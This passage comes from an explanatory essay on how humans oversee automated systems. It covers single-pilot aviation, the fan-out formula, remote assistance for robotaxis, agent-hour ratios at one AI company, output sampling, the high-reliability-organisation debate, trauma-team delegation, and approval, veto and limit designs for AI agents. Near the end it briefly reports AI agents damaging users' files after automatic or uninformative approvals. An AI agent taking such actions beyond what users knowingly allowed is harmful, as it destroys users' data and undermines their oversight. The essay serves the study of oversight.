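That is weaker than a finding that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous, but it does show who has to supply the proof. Direct proof would be very hard to get. If a fatal accident happened once in ten million flights, airlines would need about 30 million flights without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new arrangement was no worse. Researchers therefore have to examine the hazards one by one.

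IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, lists the main concerns about flying with a lone pilot as workload, threats that develop into errors because nobody deals with them, incapacitation, fatigue and security. Pilots' unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, but EASA has raised several of the same concerns in its own research.

If one of two pilots at the controls falls ill, the other will probably notice and can take over at once. With only one pilot at the controls, somebody or something has to detect the illness and wake the resting pilot. Simons and Maher (2025) judge that sensors for detecting incapacitation either don't exist or aren't reliable enough. Once woken, the resting pilot may be groggy, an effect called sleep inertia. Saghafian and colleagues cite evidence that even drivers of automated cars, who are already awake, often need about 27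 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over.

We can't judge from today's long flights how serious this would be, because pilots on those flights have planned rest periods and ample time to wake up before they return to work. A literature review for EASA concluded that researchers can't apply findings about fatigue on such flights to smaller crews, and that nobody yet knows the best balance of rest and work for those crews.

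The lone pilot would have to ask the resting one to take over even for a visit to the toilet. *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) points out that this would end the period of single-pilot flight and reduce how far the airline could extend the flight.

EASA has paused its work on single-pilot operations and wants more research and new technology first, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the cockpit would need systems to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. The crew's safety would then depend partly on the health sensors that Simons and Maher consider inadequate.

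## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

A lone pilot in cruise would still supervise only one aircraft, but in other jobs one person supervises several drones, dozens of driverless cars or a group of AI agents. The number of people or machines that one person supervises is called their span of control. With machines, it depends mainly on how often each one needs help and how long the help takes.

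### A first estimate

Fan-out is robotics researchers' term for the number of robots one person can run at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used fan-out to measure how much of a person's attention a robot demands.

The usual estimate needs two numbers. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to get it working acceptably again, including the time spent working out what is wrong. During the NT minutes in which one machine runs unattended, the person can help NT/IT others. Counting the first machine as well gives:

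fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each machine runs for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. At any moment five machines are working and the person is helping the sixth.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood illustrate the range with a car and a factory robot. A driver steers almost the whole time a car is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after a great many.

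Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. In practice, users left the robots alone for much less time than that. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. A manufacturer's figure for how long a machine can run by itself may therefore be a poor guide to how many machines one person can supervise.

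Interaction time isn't fixed either. The operator has to look over all the robots to decide which one needs help, remember what that robot was doing, solve its problem and give it a command. Olsen and Wood expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows. If looking after six machines lengthens each intervention in the example from 4 minutes to 5, the fan-out drops to 5.

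### When machines have to wait

The estimate also assumes that a machine gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that it may have to wait, either because the person is busy with another machine or because the person hasn't noticed the problem. They add the waiting time per intervention (WT) to the formula:

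fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 2 minutes of waiting, the number of machines in the example falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3. Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many a particular person will manage.

In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, using one of four versions of the planning software. In the harder sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. For example, a drone might keep circling because its operator had forgotten to order an attack.

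The 36 per cent loss came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions is tentative.

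A single figure for waiting time still makes the job look easier than it is. One person can keep up with six machines only if the machines take turns, each needing help just as the person finishes with the one before. Suppose instead that they need help at random moments, after 20 minutes on average, and that interventions vary randomly in length around an average of 4 minutes. The standard queueing model for a mechanic who looks after several machines then gives these results:

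| Machines | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Machines working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

Going from six machines to eight adds only about half a working machine and nearly doubles the wait. Olsen and Wood call this levelling-off the fan-out plateau. The person's performance would probably suffer before then. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and in this example the fifth machine takes the person past that level.

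Even these figures assume that the machines have problems independently. If a network fault stops all six at once, the average wait is 10 minutes and the last machine waits 20. This is another common-cause failure, but here the single cause overwhelms the overseer instead of defeating several safeguards.

### From four drones to 3,000 cars

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how automated the vehicles were. The range is wide because the limit depends on the whole job, so a number measured in one job can't safely be applied to another.

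Companies that run driverless cars have gone far beyond it. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Some of the fleet will be parked, so each assistant has fewer moving cars than that. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of their time a week. Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride can take an average of at most about 1.8 minutes of assistant time.

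This ratio is possible only because the assistants do so little of the driving. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they advise the car but do not steer it, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. The assistants also respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously. This removes the kind of waiting that hurt the drone operators most, as long as the car detects that it is in difficulty. If it doesn't, it won't request help, and no assistant will be watching. Many requests can also arrive at once. For example, a power cut that disabled a city's traffic lights might cause dozens of cars to request help within a few minutes.

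Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule. They worried about taxi drivers' jobs as well as road safety, so we can't infer from the ratio how many vehicles they thought one person could manage.

Outsiders have little information to judge whether any of these ratios is safe. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operations, including how often people had to intervene. The next month, Senator Markey's office (2026) reported large differences in safety practices and criticised the companies for disclosing so little. A ratio of one to 43 could be generous or reckless depending on how often the cars request help, how long each request takes and how many arrive at once.

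### One company's count of its agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures of this kind about its own staff. *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic*, an October 2026 study, draws on company records, surveys and 17 interviews. Two of its four authors are Anthropic economists, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

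According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, agents began working more hours than people in March 2026. By August, agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. In research teams, the ratio was 19 to one.

These ratios compare hours of work, so they are not spans of control. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent and any subagents it started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. If an employee makes one request and ten subagents work on it for an hour, that would count as ten hours, although the employee may have only one result to look at.

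The study's estimate of reading time is more relevant to oversight. Engineering and research employees would each need about 424 hours a week to read everything Claude produced in their interactive sessions. Someone who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of it. The estimate was 43 hours for finance and accounting staff and 35 for sales staff, so reading it all would take up most or all of their working week. Some of this output may be progress notes that nobody needs to read, but engineers clearly have to leave most of it unread.

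In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". In the drone simulation, a wait could leave an aircraft flying into a threat, but a coding agent that waits is usually just idle. An engineer can therefore take on more agents than the fan-out formula allows, though the work will be slower. The greater danger is that the engineer will shorten the queue by approving things without reading them.

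The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents also rose, from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, coordinating them and building systems to track what they do. Because these are shares of sessions, they don't show how much of the working week employees spent managing agents.

These data are non-experimental and come from one firm, which makes the agents it is studying and has staff who are unusually good at using them. Employees who took up coding agents may already have been more productive or had more ambitious projects. The study found that code changes per engineer rose about fivefold in six months, and that people did not delete or reverse Claude's code more often than human code. That is mildly reassuring about how well the staff are coping, but deletion and reversal rates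 don't capture faults that nobody has found.

Anthropic has partly addressed the shortage of human attention with more automation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Any checks in place at the time had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain, but people still have to find the rest or deal with the consequences.

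### What developers do all day with their agents

Usage records can't show how people direct their attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers who supervise coding agents at work, 12 of them every day. The developers described four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, working out a plan with it before it starts, watching it as it runs, and reviewing what it has produced.

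Each of these affects how many agents a developer can handle. Careful configuration and planning take time at the start but may let the agent run longer before it goes wrong, which lengthens neglect time. Watching has the opposite effect, because a developer who watches an agent for the 20 minutes it could have worked alone has no time for a second one. Reviewing the result is part of interaction time, and the developers found agents' code difficult to review.

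They coped by settling for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a great deal of reading and catches any fault that the tests cover, but it misses silent defects like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment.

All 17 developers were frequent users in well-resourced organisations, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews record what the developers said they did, but not how many faults they missed. Less experienced people may find the work harder. The study gives no figure for how many agents a developer can supervise well.

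### Choosing what to read

An overseer who can't read every output has to choose which ones to read. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, ten of which are faulty. The overseer has time to read 100 outputs and recognises 70 per cent of the faults she sees.

She could pick the 100 at random. They would contain one fault on average, so she would catch 0.7 a day, and on about a third of days there would be nothing to catch. A random sample is more useful for estimating the error rate because it includes kinds of fault that nobody expected, but the estimate takes time. If the number of faults doubled overnight, her next sample would contain about two instead of one, which could easily be chance.

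She could instead read the outputs that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as changes to the code that handles payments. This makes sense when people know where the serious harm lies, but it finds faults only in places someone has already identified as risky. If a harmless-looking change to a settings file can bring down the payment system, risk-based selection will miss such changes until an accident shows that settings files are risky too.

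A third option is for the system to give each output a confidence score and for the supervisor to read the 100 with the lowest scores. If those 100 contain six of the ten faults, she catches about four a day instead of 0.7. Faults also make up 6 per cent of what she reads instead of 1 per cent, which should help her stay alert. The other four faults get through however diligent she is, because they are in higher-scoring outputs that she doesn't read.

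Systems that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a level of confidence, and the least confident verdicts went to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To show that the agent and clinician together reached a target of 76 per cent, a hospital would have to send 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases for review but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with a third more cases to review. The study used saved cases and a model of the human reviewer, so it didn't measure how real clinicians would perform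 after reading hundreds of verdicts.

The confidence score can also depend on details that have little to do with the quality of the answer. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke set the model up in eight reasonable ways, for example with and without worked examples in its instructions. Each set-up agreed with human coders on 68 to 70 per cent of the questions. But a rule that sent any answer scoring below 0.99 for human review selected 0.9 per cent of the answers in one set-up and 41 per cent in another.

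This is partly because the score was the probability the model assigned to a topic code at one point in its output. In set-ups where the model reasoned before answering, that point could come before the final answer. An organisation that copied a threshold from one set-up to another could therefore stop most of its human review without noticing.

Another common approach is to run the system several times in different ways and review only the cases where the answers differ. In Yorke's experiment, the eight set-ups disagreed on 24.3 per cent of the questions, or about 291. These were well worth reading, because her standard set-up had about 59 per cent of them wrong, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. But on 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders had given a different one. Those 191 made up more than half of the standard set-up's errors, and a reviewer who read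 only the disputed questions would have seen none of them. (Human coders make mistakes too, so the model may have been right about a few.)

An overseer can combine these methods. If she reads another 20 outputs a day, drawn at random from the 900 that the system rated high-confidence, she will find a fault about once every 11 days. This adds very little to the number she catches, but over several months it would show her roughly how many faults the high-confidence outputs contain and whether that number is rising.

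## Who in an organisation should hold the authority to decide?

When an overseer's samples show that faults are becoming more common, she may have the authority to stop the system herself, or she may have to persuade a manager who has never seen the faults. The person nearest a problem usually knows most about it, while someone higher up can better judge how a decision would affect everyone else. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about whether an organisation that runs a dangerous system can have both advantages.

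### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument starts from two properties a system can have.

A system is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects the others and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. Perrow thought such a system needs central control because people have no time to consult one another, and a unit that improvises can upset every unit connected to it. Someone therefore has to work out the right responses in advance, and everyone has to follow them exactly.

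A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't immediately understand. Such a system seems to need local judgment, because nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen combination of failures. The people closest to the equipment must therefore be free to investigate odd signs and try things out.

Perrow held that some systems, including nuclear power plants, have both properties. Their operators must follow the plan immediately but also depart from it whenever it doesn't fit. He concluded that no way of dividing authority can meet both demands, and that accidents in these systems are "normal", by which he meant inevitable, even if rare.

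At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the instruments led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite this accident as one caused by operators following the instructions they had learned in training. Yet a plant would probably have other accidents if its operators set aside their instructions whenever a reading puzzled them.

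In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. He doesn't count Chernobyl or Fukushima, but he still argues that society should abandon existing nuclear plants, because nobody can split them into smaller or more independent units.

### Authority that moves to whoever knows

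The dilemma holds only if an organisation can't be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Researchers at Berkeley thought they had found organisations that were both. They studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which became the standard examples of "high-reliability organisations".

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on two aircraft carriers. Officers and crew worked almost as equals during these operations, despite the ships' steep formal hierarchy. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had the authority to halt operations without asking anyone, and a duty to do so when he saw danger. Superiors might criticise his judgment later, but they did not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Officers from different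 units planned the next day's flights by arguing and bargaining, and in the rare cases when they got stuck, a senior officer decided by direct order.

Rank still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues thought the formal hierarchy made the informal one possible, because people with settled positions have less reason to compete or hoard information. One senior officer suggested thinking of the ship as having several structures laid over one another, each applying at different times.

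La Porte and Paula Consolini later described how authority on carriers shifted with the pace of work. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe made "deference to expertise" one of five hallmarks of a reliable organisation. In a summary published by Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, decisions "migrate" to people with the relevant expertise, especially when work is moving fast. Psych Safety's guide to the research points out that this works only if junior people can act on what they notice and speak up about it.

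The answer to Perrow is that an organisation can centralise some things and decentralise others. Weick argued in 1987 that long training gives people shared assumptions, so they respond to a crisis in the same way without waiting for orders. Leaders exercise much of their control beforehand, through training and clear priorities, and the person on the spot decides. Sutcliffe told AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, that reliability requires both top-down and bottom-up authority.

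In April 1987 the carrier USS *Enterprise* made its 250,000th landing with arresting cables, which stop an aircraft on the short deck. Crews have to set the cables' four separate engines for the weight and speed of each aircraft. Over about a million settings, no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft, even though the crew changed almost completely every forty months or so. Rochlin and colleagues attribute this record to constant cross-checking, with up to a dozen people listening to the same exchanges, and to sailors' familiarity with one another's jobs. The record is therefore evidence for the whole arrangement, and much weaker evidence for mobile authority in particular.

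### Did these organisations really face the dilemma?

Scott Sagan collected near-misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so anyone who judged by that record alone would call the organisation handling them highly reliable. The near-misses suggest that luck may have contributed to the record. Researchers who choose organisations for their good records, and then look for what those organisations have in common, can't easily separate skill from luck. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the same near-misses could also show how well the defences worked.

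The definition of a high-reliability organisation is also very easy to meet. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it has avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would pass, because one that failed more often would soon have to close. They add that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other risky activities.

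A more damaging objection is that the organisations in these studies may not have had the two properties that create Perrow's dilemma. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, which leaves little room for unforeseen interactions. If these organisations lacked those properties, Perrow would have predicted their good safety records.

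Rochlin and colleagues agreed that air traffic controllers stay well away from the limits of safety, but described flight operations on aircraft carriers as closer to those limits than anything else they studied. Neither side measured coupling, so a reader can't settle the disagreement from their descriptions.

The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a ship's main task was to launch and land aircraft safely and it could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In wartime, or in a company with a deadline, safety competes with other goals, and the person with the most technical knowledge may not be the right one to weigh them. Flight operations are also only one of a carrier's many tasks, and *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research looked at parts of organisations that were not necessarily typical of the whole.

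Dulac and colleagues also point out that the sailor had limited authority, since he could stop a landing but could not order one. The decision was simple, it had to be quick, and a mistaken stop usually did little harm. Freedom to act alone is riskier when one person's decision changes the conditions for everyone else. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster in 1987, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it, but nobody saw how the decisions would combine.

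Authority also can't move to the person who understands a problem if nobody does. When foam damage led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, NASA had known for two decades that foam broke away from the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launch, but it still did not fully understand why. At any given time, the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each accepting a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. Deferring to the best-informed engineer would have been better than ignoring them, but it would not have removed the uncertainty.

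Leveson and colleagues are nearly as critical of Perrow. He classified whole industries as tightly or loosely coupled, although engineers can build very different systems within one industry. He also conceded that he might have inferred some of the classifications from accident records, which would make the argument circular. More usefully, Leveson and colleagues point out that coupling is partly a design choice. Designers can add slack to give people time to consult, which reduces the conflict between central control and local judgment. However, loosely coupled systems are often less efficient.

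This suggests that an organisation overseeing an automated system should divide authority according to the consequences of a mistaken decision. A hospital could let any radiologist switch off the haemorrhage tool at her own site, because scans would then return to the ordinary reading order. It could let only a central team change the tool's settings, because those changes would affect every site. Letting any operator switch the system off would not work for a machine that is dangerous to stop, such as an autopilot in bad weather when nobody is ready to fly.

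### How trauma teams pass the lead back and forth

Trauma surgeons often don't have the option of stopping. In *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Klein, Ziegert and colleagues studied who leads when a badly injured patient arrives at a US trauma centre that admits more than 7,000 patients a year. The team has 15 minutes to an hour to stabilise the patient. Some members may never have worked together, and some are trainees who started days earlier.

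Over two rounds, the researchers interviewed 33 staff and spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. After the first round, they wrote a tentative account of how leadership worked. In the second, they showed it to new interviewees and asked what they would change. About 40 per cent called it entirely accurate, and the rest suggested refinements. This is a common way to check an interpretation, but people may be reluctant to tell researchers that their account is wrong.

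When asked who led the team, most interviewees named three positions, in descending order of seniority: the attending surgeon, the fellow (a surgeon doing an extra year of training), and the resident assigned to that patient. Only one of them actively leads at any moment, by setting the plan and directing the others. A doctor can take the lead from someone more junior at any time, but not from someone more senior. Klein and colleagues call the rapid handing over and taking back of the lead "dynamic delegation".

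In one case, the attending came in a few minutes after a car-crash victim arrived. He looked at the patient, sat down about eight feet away and began writing notes, which left the fellow in charge. When the patient moaned several times, he got up, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and procedures, and went back to his chair. Nobody announced these changes in who was in charge. In other cases, a senior doctor took over by stepping up to the bed, asking the patient questions or starting to give orders.

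Several things affected who led:

| | Senior doctor tends to hand over the lead | Senior doctor tends to take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The patient is stable | The patient may die without immediate action |
| Novelty | The injuries are routine | The injuries are unfamiliar to the team |
| Confidence in the junior doctor | High | Low |
| Confidence in being able to repair the junior doctor's mistakes | High | Low |
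| Personal style | Relaxed | Controlling |

How much a senior doctor delegates depends partly on how confident they are that they can repair a mistake. A surgeon who can rescue an operation if it goes wrong can let a trainee attempt it. One fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". If a mistake would be irreversible, the senior doctor has less reason to wait before stepping in.

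The researchers saw few conflicts or errors, even though such frequent changes could easily cause quarrels and confusion. Standard protocols cover the first minutes of treatment, so everyone knows roughly what should happen whoever is leading. Surgeons expect to work in a clear hierarchy and to teach. Authority belongs to the position, not the person, so a resident need not feel insulted when the attending steps in. Residents stay only a month or two, so people can put up with a difficult colleague. The centre's experienced nurses also watch the residents and fetch the attending if they see one making a mistake, which makes it safer for the attending to step back.

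This is a qualitative study of one centre. Klein and colleagues did not compare the unit with one that worked differently or measure whether patients did better when leadership changed hands more often, and they say they can't claim its system is the best. They had no medical training and watched from about ten feet away, so they may have missed errors. The centre was also among the best and busiest of its kind. As with the carriers, it is hard to know which of its habits made it good without a worse unit for comparison.

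The system also takes a lot of senior doctors' time, because one has to be close enough to hear the patient moan and free enough to get up. One attending said that when two patients arrive together, he has to ask himself whether he can trust the fellow alone for ten minutes. An overseer responsible for dozens of people or machines would face that question all the time.

### Formal and real authority

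The nurses at the trauma centre often had the real authority, even though formal authority lay with the attending physician. One attending described signing something like a "blank check" for their actions, accepting responsibility as if he had given the orders himself.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a mathematical model to explain how formal and real authority can be held by different people. A superior and a subordinate have to choose among several possible projects, some of which would be harmful. Each can spend time and effort investigating the projects. The superior has probability E of learning what all of them would lead to, and the subordinate has probability e. Their preferences don't match exactly, but the subordinate's favourite project is still worth something to the superior.

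Suppose the superior has the formal right to decide. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she would do worse by choosing blindly. If neither is informed, they do nothing. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, and with each becoming informed independently of the other:

- the superior decides in 20 per cent of cases (E);
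- the subordinate's proposal decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, or (1 − E)e;
- neither is informed in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of cases, or (1 − E)(1 − e).

The organisation's records would give a very different impression. Of every 100 cases, 92 would end in a decision, each signed by the superior. But in 72 of those 92 cases (78 per cent), she would have approved a choice that she could not judge.

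Giving the subordinate the formal right to decide would therefore make a difference only when he and his superior are both informed and want different things. Both are informed in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases. If neither changed how hard they investigated, the subordinate's choice would prevail in 90 per cent of cases instead of 72.

### When approval becomes a formality

A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each of them. To see the effect, suppose she has time to investigate 20 proposals a week, and that her subordinates remain informed about 90 per cent of theirs:

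| Proposals a week | She decides | A subordinate's proposal decides | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 200 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 400 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |

Her formal authority is the same in every row, and she has not necessarily become careless. Urgency has a similar effect in the model. When a decision loses its value quickly, a superior gains less by investigating, so she approves sooner and with less knowledge.

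Aghion and Tirole do not regard this as entirely bad, because a subordinate who expects to get his way has more reason to investigate. Formal delegation strengthens that incentive. Suppose the superior is informed about half of all cases, and her preferred project is worth 60 per cent as much to the subordinate as his own. If she keeps the right to decide, his research affects the outcome only when she is uninformed, so it is worth 0.5 times the benefit he gets from his own project. If he has the right to decide, his research also lets him choose his project over hers when she is informed and gain the remaining 40 per cent, so it is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. In the model he therefore works harder, while the superior investigates less and loses some control.

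A superior who keeps the right to decide may also hear less from her subordinate. He might know something that would make her investigation easier. In the model, he gains by telling her only if her preferred project would give him enough of the benefit he would get from his own. That share must exceed his chance of being informed. If he is informed 90 per cent of the time, he keeps quiet unless her choice is worth more than 90 per cent as much to him as his own. This reason for silence is separate from fear of the superior's reaction, so a friendlier superior would not remove it.

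These results apply to work where someone has to discover what to do, such as finding out why an automated system has begun to fail. Aghion and Tirole point out that the results reverse when both sides already know which action is wrong. Someone tempted to fake a safety check will behave better if a superior is more likely to inspect the work. An organisation could therefore give engineers wide discretion over how to diagnose a fault while closely auditing whether they carried out the required tests.

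The model also makes blind approval look safer than it often is. An uninformed superior approves because she assumes that her subordinate's proposal won't leave her worse off than doing nothing. That may be reasonable for a marketing plan, but if a wrong approval could release a dangerous dose of radiation, she should refuse or delay until she knows more. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, since a busy manager can't interfere too much. Before following that advice, a hospital or a power plant should ask how much harm the worst unexamined proposal could do.

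They do describe a compromise that resembles the trauma centre's. A subordinate can start work without permission, and the superior can stop it later. Stopping it causes some loss, so she will step in only when a lot is at stake, and the subordinate still has good reason to investigate. This protects her only if she can find out about a serious mistake before the damage is done.

Klein and colleagues cite a study in which Carrie Leana measured delegation at an insurance company by how large a claim each adjuster could settle alone. Supervisors delegated less when the decision was more important, and more to competent adjusters they trusted. This agrees with Aghion and Tirole's prediction about which decisions superiors hand over, but the study didn't test whether delegation made the adjusters work harder.

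### Do flatter teams perform better?

In *The Path to Glory Is Paved With Hierarchy*, Ronay, Greenaway and colleagues (2012) used an exercise to make people feel powerful or powerless before they worked in small groups. When the task required close coordination, groups that mixed the two did better than groups in which everyone felt powerful or everyone felt powerless. This kind of hierarchy made no such difference when members could work separately. However, a brief exercise is a weak substitute for real rank, and nobody in these groups had the right to overrule anyone else.

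The wider evidence, however, slightly favours less hierarchical teams. *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) pooled 54 studies of 13,914 teams and found that more hierarchical teams performed a little worse, with a corrected correlation of −0.08. The analysis linked this harm to conflict within teams. It was greater in teams whose members changed often, had different skills or could change places in the hierarchy. Hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous.

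Trauma teams have changing members with very different skills, so by these results their steep hierarchy should cause trouble. They may avoid it because leadership passes between members while their ranking stays the same, so a resident can lead for ten minutes without becoming the attending's rival. This is a guess about why one unit had few conflicts. The average across thousands of ordinary teams may also be a poor guide to emergencies.

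The best arrangement can change with the situation, even within one kind of team. In a survey-based study of trauma teams, Yun, Faraj and Sims (2005) found that directive leadership was more effective when injuries were severe or the team was inexperienced. Leadership that gave members more say was more effective when injuries were less severe and the team was experienced, and it offered more chances to learn. Klein and colleagues likewise doubt that dynamic delegation would help a whole team learn something new together. They cite research showing that heart surgery teams adopting an unfamiliar procedure benefited when their leaders played down differences in status.

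The experiments on teams that monitor automation provide little evidence on who should be in charge. The pairs in Skitka's flight simulation had a pilot and a co-pilot, whereas the partners in the simulated chemical plant had equal roles. But the tasks also differed, and neither experiment compared pairs with and without a leader. A direct test would give crews with and without a leader the same imperfect aid, and measure how many of the aid's failures each crew caught and how quickly the crew acted on them.

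## Which decisions can be handed to the machine, and how are they taken back?

An organisation that lets a machine make a decision needs a way to take it back before damage is done, just as a surgeon who lets a resident lead can step back in when the patient moans. How much time people have to intervene depends on the terms on which they delegated the decision.

### Approval, veto or limits

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's customer database and finds 40 accounts that look like duplicates. The company could require an employee's approval before the agent deletes them. It could let the agent delete them after 30 minutes unless an employee vetoes it. Or it could let the agent delete accounts without asking, as long as it deletes no more than 50 a day, skips any account with an unpaid order, and keeps a backup of each deleted account for 30 days.

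| | Acts only after approval | Acts unless vetoed | Acts freely within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee must know | Whether these 40 accounts are duplicates | The same, and that the clock is running | In advance, which deletions could do harm; afterwards, how to spot a wrong one |
| How much time she has | As long as she likes, but the work waits | 30 minutes | None beforehand, then 30 days to restore an account |
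| What happens if she does nothing | The accounts stay | The agent deletes them | The agent deletes them, and after 30 days nobody can restore them |

Suppose she recognises 70 per cent of bad requests when she looks at them, but is away or busy for one request in five. If the agent needs her approval, requests that arrive while she is unavailable wait for her, and she stops 70 per cent of the bad ones. If she has only a veto, she stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent, because the agent goes ahead with everything she didn't see, but no good request waits longer than 30 minutes. A veto therefore makes sense where delay is harmful and somebody is reliably on duty.

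Limits instead cap the total damage. If someone checks a sample of deletions every week, the agent can have wrongly deleted at most 350 accounts since the last check, and the company can restore them all. If the checks are 60 days apart, the maximum is 3,000, and the backups for half of those accounts have already expired. The limits also cover only the dangers their author thought of. A limit that protects accounts with unpaid orders, for example, might still let the agent delete an account that is evidence in a lawsuit.

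Companies combine these arrangements in their AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask permission only when an action would reach outside it. Another agent, Devin, asks the user to approve its whole plan and later the finished change.

Approval offers little protection if the request doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script also approves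 whatever the script contains.

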